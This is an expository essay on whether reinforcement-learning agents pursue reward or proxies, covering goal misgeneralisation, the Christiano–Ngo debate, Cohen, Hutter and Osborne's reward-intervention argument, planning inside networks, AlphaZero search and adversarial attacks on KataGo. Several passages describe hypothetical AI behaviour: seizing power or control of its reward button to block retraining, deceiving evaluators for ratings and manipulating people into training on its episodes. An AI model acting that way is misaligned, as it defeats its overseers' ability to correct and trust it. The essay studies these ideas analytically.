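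One proposal is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the policy's return. An adversary looks for levels where regret is high, and training then reduces it there. If the adversary is perfect and training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy also falls at most ε short of optimal on any mix of levels from the same collection. In grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomly generated levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Methods that searched for high-regret levels were more robust, although they did not always find a policy with minimal worst-case regret.

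This guarantee assumes that developers can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on those levels. In the game with the switch, a policy that goes for the coin earns 10 of the 20 available points, so its regret is 10. The adversary would therefore keep choosing switch levels until the policy learned to press the switch. Minimising regret brings a policy closer to maximising its training reward, which helps the developers only if that reward is correct.

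*CoinRun* describes an alternative in which the agent, ACE, continued to learn from levels with moved coins but received no reward information there. Its developers report that it generalised to the intended goal.

Which goal a network learns can also depend on what it learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape. They then trained some of the agents again with a different object. Afterwards, 108 agents faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent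 of the remaining pairs. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although training had never required them to choose between two goals.

These agents generally followed shape more than colour. An earlier maze agent mostly followed colour. Langosco and colleagues trained it to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both experiments used PPO in mazes, so even in similar settings there is no simple rule about which feature a network will follow.

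Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history. It works much like the two-weight policy above. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until the goal's value reaches a set level, and more salient features get a larger share of the increase.

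Suppose that level is 5 and shape receives four times colour's share. An agent that trains on red crosses then values the cross shape at 4 and red at 1. If it next trains on red diamonds, red already contributes 1 of the 5 points. The remaining 4 points raise the diamond shape to 3.2 and red to 1.8. The cross shape stays at 4, because no crosses appear. The agent would still pick a red cross over a red diamond 69 per cent of the time, although it reaches the diamond reliably in its latest training levels.

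The real agents showed the same tendencies. Values from the first stage persisted, and features that occurred in both stages became stronger and hindered the learning of new ones. The model used 57 fitted numbers to describe 298 agents, whose networks each had 4.8 million parameters. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained little of the overall variation. The study used one type of network and one training run per agent, but it is good evidence that training history shapes which proxy an agent pursues. It didn't test whether an agent would choose reward over the task, because no agent could get the reward without reaching an object.

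### Selection for reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training selects for whatever accompanies reward as strongly as for reward itself. He is responding to the common expectation that trained agents will pursue reward because training selects for it. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. This is correct for the training levels in the first table, where nothing distinguishes the policies. It is no longer correct when training sometimes presents reward without the feature that usually accompanies it, or the feature without reward. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of the levels was enough to make a difference.

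Turner also appeals to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue fitness above all else. Langosco and colleagues draw the same analogy, noting that people care about food and love, which are easier to pursue than having many descendants and provide feedback much sooner. They also cite earlier work showing that an agent with limited experience or computing power can sometimes earn more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy. A learner may therefore adopt a proxy because it works better in practice, not only because the training data failed to rule it out.

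The evolutionary example shows that selecting for something does not always produce agents that pursue it, but it is weaker evidence about how often this happens in machine learning. Our ancestors had no concept of genes while evolution was shaping what they cared about, so they could not have aimed at spreading them. A network that has learned about its own training could represent reward, and in that case the analogy gives less reason to think it would pursue something else.

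The commenter who had said that agents maximise reward on their training points also pointed out that agents trained on a video game score still play fairly well from a new starting position, and that image classifiers correctly label pictures they weren't trained on. He expected an agent in a new situation to pursue a plausible extrapolation of its reward, something that nearly matches the reward in training and in similar situations. In CoinRun, "go right" is such an extrapolation.

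Turner accepted that a trained agent would probably get more reward than a network with random parameters, but he considered this a weak prediction and preferred to work out which proxies an agent was likely to learn. He thought there was about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that agents would base their decisions mainly on something very close to reward, and about a 60 per cent chance that they would value reward at least somewhat for its own sake.

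Both views fit the CoinRun results. The agents did nearly as well as possible on new levels of the usual kind, as the commenter would expect, but their success was mostly accidental when the coin was moved. An agent that extrapolates plausibly can thus earn high returns in similar situations without preferring reward to the task.

Developers cannot select directly for behaviour they never observe. Turner compared this to hiring a dogsitter when you cannot watch what applicants will do alone in the house. Rejecting an applicant who steals during the interview helps only to the extent that people who steal in front of you also steal when you are away. Similarly, selecting a network for its behaviour in training affects its behaviour in new situations only to the extent that the two are correlated, and the network's inductive bias determines how strong that correlation is.

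### Christiano and Ngo on reward as a goal

Christiano and Ngo debated how a trained policy would act in new situations while discussing researcher Ajeya Cotra's scenario, in which an AI seizes power to get more reward. Christiano argued that one can predict that an agent will get high reward without knowing anything about its internal reasoning. If training has selected a policy that finds creative ways to earn reward across a very broad range of situations, then "gets a lot of reward" is among the most robust predictions about what it will do in a new one.

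He acknowledged that the same argument works for anything that perfectly accompanied reward in training. The prediction is therefore strong only in situations where reward and these other things still occur together. Training also has to vary in the right ways. CoinRun's training levels had endlessly varied obstacles, but the coin was always in the same place, so the agents became good at passing obstacles without learning to look for the coin.

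Ngo thought reward would be a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and policies do not observe it during an episode, whereas they constantly observe things such as text or images. He compared this to evolution, where caring about children is easier to learn than caring about genes. Christiano replied that models will understand the idea of reward during training, so a better comparison would be between wanting children and wanting to leave a legacy. People want both, he said, although they never observe their own legacy.

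Christiano also pointed out that some systems are explicitly trained to predict reward, which makes it hard to call reward a remote concept for them. But such training doesn't guarantee that a network learns the concept of reward. The CoinRun critic was trained only to predict reward, and it learned to recognise the end of the level. Ngo's argument is also weaker for language models, which can read about training and reward before reinforcement learning begins. In a 2025 note on his essay, Turner said he had not realised this in 2022, and that training on human feedback might well reinforce reasoning about reward.

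Christiano's best argument is that when reward differs from the task in training, updates favour a model that optimises for ratings over one that optimises only for the task, because the first gets more reward. Human evaluators make mistakes, so he expects such cases to be common.

Suppose evaluators reject 5 per cent of correct answers because they look wrong. With a reward of 1 for each accepted answer, a policy that always answers correctly earns 0.95 on average, while one that anticipates the evaluators could earn up to 1. This advantage is larger than the 0.9 per cent that was enough to change what the CoinRun agents learned. However, the policy must be able to predict the mistakes from its inputs, since no policy can exploit random errors. It must also have learned something as general as "get a good rating". It might instead do the task and pick up a few separate habits, such as writing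 longer answers or sounding more confident. If those habits account for most of the evaluators' mistakes, they earn almost the same reward, and what the policy learns is again underdetermined. Christiano similarly conceded that actually optimising reward does not do much better than various mixtures of simple rules.

Ngo also asked what an agent that wanted reward would do after training, when its actions no longer earn any. He thought it would mainly try to persuade people to add the current episode to the training data. If they told it that they would add only episodes with serious misbehaviour, it would misbehave just enough to qualify. Christiano answered that training would discourage this, because the misbehaviour would get a low reward in the episodes that people did add. He expected training to favour agents that maximise their reward as if the episode would be added, without trying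 to get it added.

This assumption has a clear meaning if developers train on a random sample of the episodes in which people use the system. For any such episode, one can ask what reward it would have earned if it had been in the sample. Turner asked what the reward would be if the agent had copied itself to another server and its original laboratory had blown up. Christiano agreed that reward is ambiguous in such cases but said it is clear enough in a typical episode.

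The disagreement had narrowed by the end. Ngo doubted that agents would learn to want reward for its own sake beyond the current episode. He found it plausible that they would want reward within an episode, or pursue some other long-term goal and earn high reward in training as a means to it. Christiano gave roughly even odds that training would find policies that care about being rated well, an idea he considered natural. The experiments with coins and mazes cannot settle this, because their agents had no evaluators to deceive and no knowledge of how their training worked.

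### An agent that has to infer its goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach the much stronger conclusion that an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes has a reason to take control of how it receives reward. When people send this agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, it has to work out what satisfied them. One possibility is the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent has received was one that someone sent.

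Suppose the delivery robot were such an agent and were unsure whether its goal is to deliver parcels or to receive points. Both hypotheses fit all its past deliveries. The robot can test them by rolling over the 20-point button in cell 1 instead of delivering its parcel. If the goal is to deliver parcels, it loses one delivery, worth 8.1. If the goal is to receive points, pressing the button earns 11.9 more than a delivery, in the test and in every later episode. Even if the robot gives the points hypothesis a probability of only 1 per cent, it should run the test if it expects at least 68 episodes and counts them equally. When it presses the button, it receives points without making a delivery, which contradicts the idea that people reward deliveries alone.

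Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe their agent as planning in an unknown environment and make the argument conditional on a few assumptions. A trained network can fail to meet what the argument requires in several ways:

| What the argument requires | How a trained network may differ |
|---|---|
| The agent treats reward as evidence about its goal | A finished PPO policy usually receives no reward as input and does not revise a goal |
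| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person, including about where reward comes from | The CoinRun agents did not even learn that reward came from the coin |
| It plans, and weighs the cost of an experiment against what it could learn | A policy may respond to situations by habit without comparing outcomes |
| It has no strong bias towards the intended goal over the reward signal | Inductive bias may favour visible features of the task |
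| Experiments are cheap, and it can gain and keep control of the reward | It may lack the necessary actions, or people may stop it |

The bias in the fourth row would prevent the experiment only if it were very strong. Even if the robot gave the points hypothesis a probability of one in a million, the test would be worthwhile if it expected about 680,000 episodes. But this calculation applies only to an agent that is uncertain about its goal and acts to resolve the uncertainty, and the single-parameter robot does neither.

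A critic in an online discussion accepted that an advanced agent would think of the reward hypothesis, but doubted that the agent would act on it. He compared the agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, and avoids them because they would change what he wants. Cohen replied that the deeper motive doesn't matter. If an agent refines its idea of success according to the rewards it observes, and pursues success, it is deliberately optimising reward. This is true of the agent Cohen describes, but the monk doesn't revise his idea of success according to reward. Applying the argument to a trained network would require showing that the network revises its goals in this way.

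An AI might also seize control of its reward button without wanting reward. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on these ideas, suggested that an AI would probably want that control to prevent further training from changing its values. An observer therefore could not tell from the seizure alone whether the AI wanted reward.

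## Policies that plan or learn while acting

The delivery robot with a single parameter walks past the 20-point test button because nothing in it predicts what the button would do. Another robot might carry a map of the points available in each cell and choose the route with the highest discounted total. From cell 2, turning left is worth 20 points and walking right is worth 8.1, so this robot would turn left the first time a button appeared on its map, even if it had never pressed one.

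Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, argued against Turner in several online exchanges that a planner can optimise without first experiencing every state. A planner can predict where an action leads, whereas a Q-learner has to try it to find out. In his example, a person who is told where the cheese has been moved goes straight there, while a mouse needs at least a few wasted trips.

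The argument does not establish what the agent plans for. If the robot scored routes by whether the parcel reaches the depot, it would use the same map to plan a route past the button. Planning also requires computation, which for sparse sampling grows exponentially with search depth, so practical planners stop searching early and estimate the value of the remaining steps.

Another participant in one of these exchanges doubted that planning would usually win. They argued that it would win only if its predictions were accurate enough that the highest-rated action wasn't just the most overrated one, if nothing in the environment exploited its errors, and if no simpler habit did as well with the same amount of computation. Gwern answered that errors and opponents affect model-free policies too, and that the question had not included a limit on computation.

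### The switching bandit

Turner had restricted his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Gwern argued that the thesis fails even for these methods, because they can train a network that itself learns or plans. For example, a network trained with REINFORCE may contain a model of the environment, even though REINFORCE itself does not use one.

His example is a bandit problem, here a choice between two levers, called arms. Suppose the left arm pays 1 point on 80 per cent of pulls and the right arm on 20 per cent. A network that receives no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns always to pull left. If someone then stops the training and swaps the arms, the network keeps pulling left and earns about 20 points in 100 pulls instead of 80.

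Now suppose the network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next, and it receives its past actions and rewards as input. Each training session lasts 100 pulls, and in 1 per cent of sessions the arms are swapped before the first pull. The best possible policy uses Bayes' rule to update the odds of a swap, which start at 1 to 99. A pull on the left arm fails 80 per cent of the time if the arms are swapped and 20 per cent if they are not, so each failure on that arm multiplies the odds by 4 and each success divides them by 4.

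| Failures in a row | Odds of a swap | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| 2 | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 to 99 | 39% |
| 4 | 256 to 99 | 72% |

A Bayesian therefore changes arms once failures outnumber successes by four. In a session with swapped arms, this policy spends about 7 pulls on the wrong arm on average and earns about 76 points. In an ordinary session, the chance that it ever changes arms through bad luck is at most 1 in 256, which lowers its average score by less than a hundredth of a point.

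A network that has learned this policy adapts without any change to its parameters. It also handles histories that were absent from its training. A session of 100 pulls has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sequences of successes and failures, and training can cover only a negligible share of them. Training doesn't need to cover them all, because a single running count contains everything that matters for the next pull.

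However, training must include some swaps. Averaged over all sessions, the Bayesian policy earns 79.95 points and the fixed policy 79.4, a difference of 0.7 per cent. This incentive is small, but similar in size to the one that led CoinRun agents to pursue a moved coin. If the arms never changed during training, the fixed policy would be very slightly better, and nothing in training would favour learning from failures. Training has to cover the kind of change here, but not each individual state.

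Gwern added that a network with an extra input showing which arm currently gives reward would learn to use it, and could change arms without a single failure. He also pointed out that the process can run in reverse. Planning takes a lot of computation, so once a planner has solved the problem, a simpler rule can replace it. In this bandit, a counter that changes arms at a lead of four makes exactly the same choices as a network that computes the expected reward of each arm, so nobody could tell them apart from a record of their pulls. Only the network fits the fourth reading of "approximate reward maximiser", that the policy computes its actions from an internal representation of reward.

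Experiments support the claim that model-free training can produce such learners. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues used the policy-gradient method TRPO to train recurrent networks that received their past rewards as input and kept their memory across several episodes of the same task. On new bandit problems, the networks did about as well as human-designed bandit algorithms, though they did noticeably worse than the best one in the hardest setting, which had 50 arms.

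In *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-optimal Agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared both the behaviour and the internal computation of trained networks with those of Bayesian agents. They used prediction and bandit tasks simple enough for them to work out the Bayesian solution. The networks behaved almost like the Bayesian agents, and the internal states of each could be translated into those of the other well enough for each to simulate the other approximately. This is good evidence for learning inside a trained policy, but "Bayes-optimal" here is relative to the mix of tasks in training. There is no reason to expect a network trained on the bandit above to respond sensibly if both arms stop giving rewards and a third one appears.

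### Plans inside a model-free network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. For this reason, Sokoban is a common test of planning.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network trained by model-free reinforcement learning to play the box-pushing game Sokoban. The network runs its layers several times before each move, but its designers gave it no search procedure and no model of the game. Simple linear classifiers applied to its activations could predict, for individual squares, the direction in which the player would later enter the square or push a box off it. To test whether the network used this information or merely produced it as a by-product,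 the researchers altered the activations to represent a different route, and the network tended to follow the new route. During training, these plans emerged at about the same time as the network began to play better when given extra time to compute.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) later described parts of the mechanism. It reported that the network stores future pushes in groups of activations, one for each direction. The network's weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative path can develop.

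Gwern's claim that model-free training can produce a planner therefore holds for at least one network. But these plans are for putting boxes on marked squares, which is what training rewarded, so they don't show whether the network would pursue reward from another source. A network that plans can pursue a proxy for reward, just as one that acts from habit can.

### What an AlphaZero search maximises

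AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, plans explicitly. Gwern cited it as a clear case of a system that optimises reward, because it searches through possible continuations of a game whose rules determine who has won. Turner agreed that a search optimises reward if it scores its final positions by reward and largely determines which move is chosen, but he denied that this describes AlphaZero as a whole. How the program chooses a move shows how far each of them is right.

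AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability P for each move, called the prior, which reflects how promising the move looks before any search. The other is a value between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, set out the search that uses them. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down a tree of continuations, always taking the move with the highest score

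Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Here N is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, N_total is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Q is the average value of the positions reached through the move, from the point of view of the player who makes it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result instead. It then adds this value to the average for every move along the path. After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the move they took most often.

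Zhou and Riis reproduce AlphaZero's figures for a chess position in which the best move is to d5. The prior was 10.2 per cent for this move and 29.8 per cent for a move to d3. But after AlphaZero had searched 64 positions, the estimated chance of winning was 87.1 per cent for d5 and 60.1 per cent for d3, or values of 0.74 and 0.20.

A simplified calculation shows how search can override the prior. Suppose these are the only two moves, the estimates stay fixed, an untried move has Q = 0, and c = 1.5. The first six simulations go to d3. Its score is then 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36, while the score for d5 has risen to 0.38 because the search has not yet tried it. The seventh simulation therefore goes to d5 and returns 0.74, and the next 70 also go to d5.

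In the middle of a game, few simulations reach the end, so nearly all the numbers in such a calculation are the network's estimates. Training fits those estimates to the results of self-play games, where a win is the reward. Because AlphaZero selects moves using an explicit prediction of reward, it fits the fourth reading better than most trained systems do. Turner is right that a prediction of reward is different from reward, and that the quality of play depends on what the network has learned. Gwern's description becomes more accurate near the end of a game, when many simulations reach positions where the rules decide the winner.

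The prior also limits what the search can find. Suppose a tournament adds a rule under which one strange-looking move wins immediately. The search program has the new rule, but the network was trained without it and gives the move a prior of 0.01 per cent. If the favourite move has a value of 0.2 and c is 1.5, the search first tries the winning move after about 1.8 million simulations, whereas AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 per move. With a prior of 1 per cent, the search would find the win within a few hundred simulations. The obstacle is the same as with the StarCraft glitch, although here the program would register the win as soon as it tried the move.

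The search in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, finds some forced checkmates quickly and misses others. In one position that Zhou and Riis describe, White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. The policy network gave the sacrifice a prior probability of 16 per cent and a knight move 61 per cent, but the search found the checkmate after examining 15 positions. In another position, with a forced checkmate in five, the first move had a prior of 16.5 per cent, and the program had still not found the win after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis note that alpha-beta search, an older method, would typically find it almost instantly.

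*Chess AI* (2021) reports a more extreme case, a composed puzzle in which Leela missed a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions. Of these, 92.5 per cent came after the same first move. Elsewhere, the same selectivity can help Leela find the best line after examining orders of magnitude fewer positions than Stockfish, a leading conventional program.

At ordinary search budgets, more search still changes the chosen move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested one fixed network with different amounts of search against the same opponent. The network's score rose from 0.318 at 200 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation) to 0.748 at 1,600. Over the middle and upper part of the range, each doubling added about 81 Elo points of playing strength, enough to turn an even match into an expected score of about 61 per cent. The program chose the same move with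 600 visits as with 10,000 in only 72.4 per cent of positions. A different choice need not be a mistake, because a position can have several good moves, but it does mean that 600 visits were too few to reach the move that the program's own estimates favoured after more search.

### Chess endgames with known answers

Nobody knows the best move in most chess positions, but endgame tablebases give it for positions with up to seven pieces, based on exhaustive calculation. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to check Leela in endgames with three and four pieces. They tested every position in which a move could turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, leaving out mirror images and trivial cases. They counted only such moves as mistakes, so Leela was not penalised for winning slowly.

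The test covered about 20.7 million positions and two versions of the network, an early one after only 60 training updates and a strong one from 2021. Adding up their counts over all nine types of endgame gives these error rates:

| Network | Highest prior, no search | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made 714 mistakes, or about one in every 29,000 positions. It made none in the three-piece endgames. More than half of its mistakes, 423, came in the endgame where each side has a king and a pawn.

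These are the best available measurements of how close an AlphaZero-style program comes to optimal play, and they show that planning and training each remove most of the remaining errors. They are less informative about unfamiliar states. Twenty million positions is small compared with the number generated in self-play, so many of them may have appeared in Leela's training. The middle game, which tablebases don't cover, might also be much harder.

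Haque and colleagues grouped positions in the queen against rook endgame by the number of moves to the decisive outcome, and the network without search did worse in groups that contained few positions. Only 3.4 per cent of the positions tested were draws, and in those the network chose a losing move about 2 per cent of the time. The positions that were rare in the test may also have been rare in training, which would explain the pattern, but the researchers left a count of the training data to future work.

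Search can also replace a correct move with a wrong one. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network gave the pawn move a slightly higher prior, 0.356 against 0.348, but gave the king move a higher value, 0.146 against 0.105. Without search, the program would have played the pawn move. With up to 1,600 simulations it played the king move, and it settled on the pawn move only from about 2,700 onwards, when the search was deep enough to confirm the win. In another position, the wrong move had both the higher prior and the higher value, and the program needed about 12,000 simulations to correct the error. Planning with inaccurate values can thus be worse than following the prior, until the search is deep enough to replace the estimates with actual results.

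### A small game that is hard to learn

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Players can work out who can win by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against perfect play, and otherwise that player can win.

Suppose the heaps in a game of Nim are 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, which are 001, 010, 100, 100 and 011 in binary. Each column contains an even number of ones, so the player to move is losing. If one heap is hidden, the others give no clue to who is ahead, because the hidden heap could make all the counts even or leave some odd. In chess or Go, by contrast, seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea of the whole position.

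Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, which held 1, 3, 5 and so on counters at the start. They used a recurrent network and more search for the larger boards. They checked how often the network's value identified the winning player. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Accuracy of the value |
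|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% |

With seven heaps, the network's preferred moves were also hardly better than random. The program still got better at beating its earlier versions, until its progress stalled after about 420 rounds of training.

Seven-heap Nim has fewer positions than a photograph has pixels, and a computer could store the right answer for each in a table. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, yet similar methods produce programs that beat every professional. The size of the state space therefore cannot explain why these methods learn Go but not seven-heap Nim. The games differ in whether the patterns a network learns from some positions carry over to others. However, Zhou and Riis's Nim experiment was small, with 128 units in the recurrent layer and 100 self-play games collected at a time. A larger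 network or a different way of presenting the board might do better, though they say that adjusting the training settings was largely ineffective.

They also distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the standard starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. One of their examples is a board with a heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. After that, every move removes a single heap, and the opponent runs out of moves first. A program can become a champion at this game by learning that one move, but to become an expert it would have to tell whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even in positions that its own play never reaches. A champion gets near-maximal return in familiar situations, so it satisfies the first reading of "approximate reward maximiser"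 but not the second.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, an opponent can steer the game into unfamiliar positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to do this against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies. Training the main version took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

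The attacker plays poor Go and loses to human amateurs. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

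Other researchers and KataGo's own developers have since tried to close the gap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence by training new attackers against each. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same project, gives further results for one of the networks. In this table, visits again measure the amount of search for each of the defender's moves:

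| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no special training | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 1 million | 82% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
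| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a vision transformer, a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The figures are rough, because those for a million or more visits come from 50 games each and the one for 100,000 comes from 40. But a perfect player that took each colour in half the games would lose at most half of them, because one side must have a winning strategy when draws are impossible. KataGo in 2022 was therefore very far from optimal against this opponent, although it was much stronger than any human in normal play.

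Search reduced the losses. Without it, the 2022 network lost all 1,000 games in one test. The reduction supports Gwern's view that planners are less vulnerable than policies that act without planning. But KataGo still lost most games with ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The other participant's worry about planning on inaccurate values was also justified, because a search that relies on the network's evaluations of distant positions can repeat the same error millions of times.

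The defences worked well against the attacks they were designed for. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a later network using just 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing in time. That attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it was less effective against deeper search.

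KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network, which combines information from neighbouring points, learns a local test of whether a group of stones is safe, and that the test fails for large rings. The transformer doesn't combine information this way, but it lost too. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* thought that some of the newer attacks looked more like a horizon problem, in which the attacker delays the collapse until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect.

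Throughout these games, KataGo chooses moves by their predicted chance of winning, so its losses are failures of capability rather than signs that it has learned another goal. The losses show that a system can fit the fourth reading but not the second. They also show how much a high return depends on the opponents in training, since the attacker needs only legal moves that KataGo itself would be unlikely to play.

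These win rates may no longer apply to the best version of KataGo. Its training site announced a new and very strong large network in April 2026, almost two years after the latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked. The new network's greater strength in normal games is weak evidence that it would resist a newly trained attacker, because the earlier networks were already superhuman when they lost.

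## When "it maximises reward" is a useful description

KataGo's losses and the single-parameter robot's near-perfect score show that returns alone are a poor guide to how a policy chooses its actions. Finding a reward that would make a policy's behaviour optimal is not, by itself, evidence that the policy maximises reward, because such a reward exists for every policy.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

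The delivery robot has a choice to make in three states, cells 2, 3 and 4, so it has eight possible fixed policies. One of them goes left in cell 2, right in cell 3 and left in cell 4. Starting from cell 3, it shuttles between cells 3 and 4 forever. With γ = 0.9, it does as follows under three different rewards:

| Reward | Return from cells 2, 3 and 4 | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for entering cell 5, 2 for entering cell 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 8.1, 9, 10 |
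| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| −1 for each move this policy would not make, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the reward is always zero, all eight policies are optimal. The reward in the last row makes this policy the only optimal one, but that reward is just the policy in another notation, and nobody could have written it down without knowing the policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of recovering a reward from behaviour, so this problem arises there too. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, a problem they call degeneracy, so they prefer rewards that separate the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the usual example is a constant reward, which fits any behaviour.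 In the corridor, that constant has to be zero, because a point for every step would favour policies that never finish.

The claim that a policy maximises *some* reward therefore can't be false. It has content if the reward is fixed before anyone looks at the behaviour. Only one of the eight policies is optimal for the designers' reward, so the claim that the robot maximises that reward could easily have been false. Limiting the candidates to simple rewards also gives the claim content. If a reward may only give positive points for entering the end cells, in any amounts, just four of the eight policies can be optimal. The shuttling policy is not one of them, because if going right is best in cell 3, entering cell 5 must give at least as much reward as entering cell 1, and then going right is also best in cell 4.

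The same problem arises with language models. *IR$^3$* (2026) describes a way to recover a reward from a model trained on human feedback. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each response by a factor that depends on reward, so the reward is the logarithm of that factor, up to a constant for each prompt. If training raised one response from 1 to 20 per cent and lowered another from 10 to 5 per cent, their rewards would be 3.0 and −0.7. But any change in behaviour yields such numbers, including one caused by a programming error. *IR$^3$* also acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same policy. The method trains a separate network to tell the trained model's responses from the original model's. The recovered reward becomes informative when it predicts responses to prompts that were not used to fit it.

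In a fair test, researchers therefore specify the reward and the situations in advance. They then check whether assuming that the policy pursues this reward predicts its actions better than other descriptions do, after allowing for how complicated each description is.

### Agents and devices

Two formal tests work this way. Both start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing a system. A device description gives the output for each input, while an agent description names something the system optimises. Their example is a triangle that moves around a grid world with four coloured balloons.

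The device description uses 24 contexts, each a combination of the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Each context has its own probabilities for the four possible moves. These probabilities are unknown in advance, so the test averages over all their possible values. If the triangle makes the same move n times in one context, the average probability of those n moves is 6/((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

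In the agent description, the goal is one of the four balloons, each with a prior probability of 1/4. The triangle makes a best move towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the test averages over all values of ε. If all T moves are the only best ones for a balloon, the average probability is 1/(T + 1). With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

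Suppose the triangle makes 20 moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon. Under the agent description, the probability of this path is about 1/4 × 1/21, or 1/84. If the moves fall into four contexts, and the triangle makes the same move all five times in each, the probability under the device description is (1/56)^4, or about 1 in 10 million. The odds are more than 100,000 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. If 20 equally regular moves take the triangle in a circle instead, the probability is still about 1 in 10 million under the device description, but it is much lower than before under the agent description, because many of the moves go the wrong way for every balloon.

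Orseau and colleagues report the negative logarithm of each probability, so the lower number marks the better description:

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

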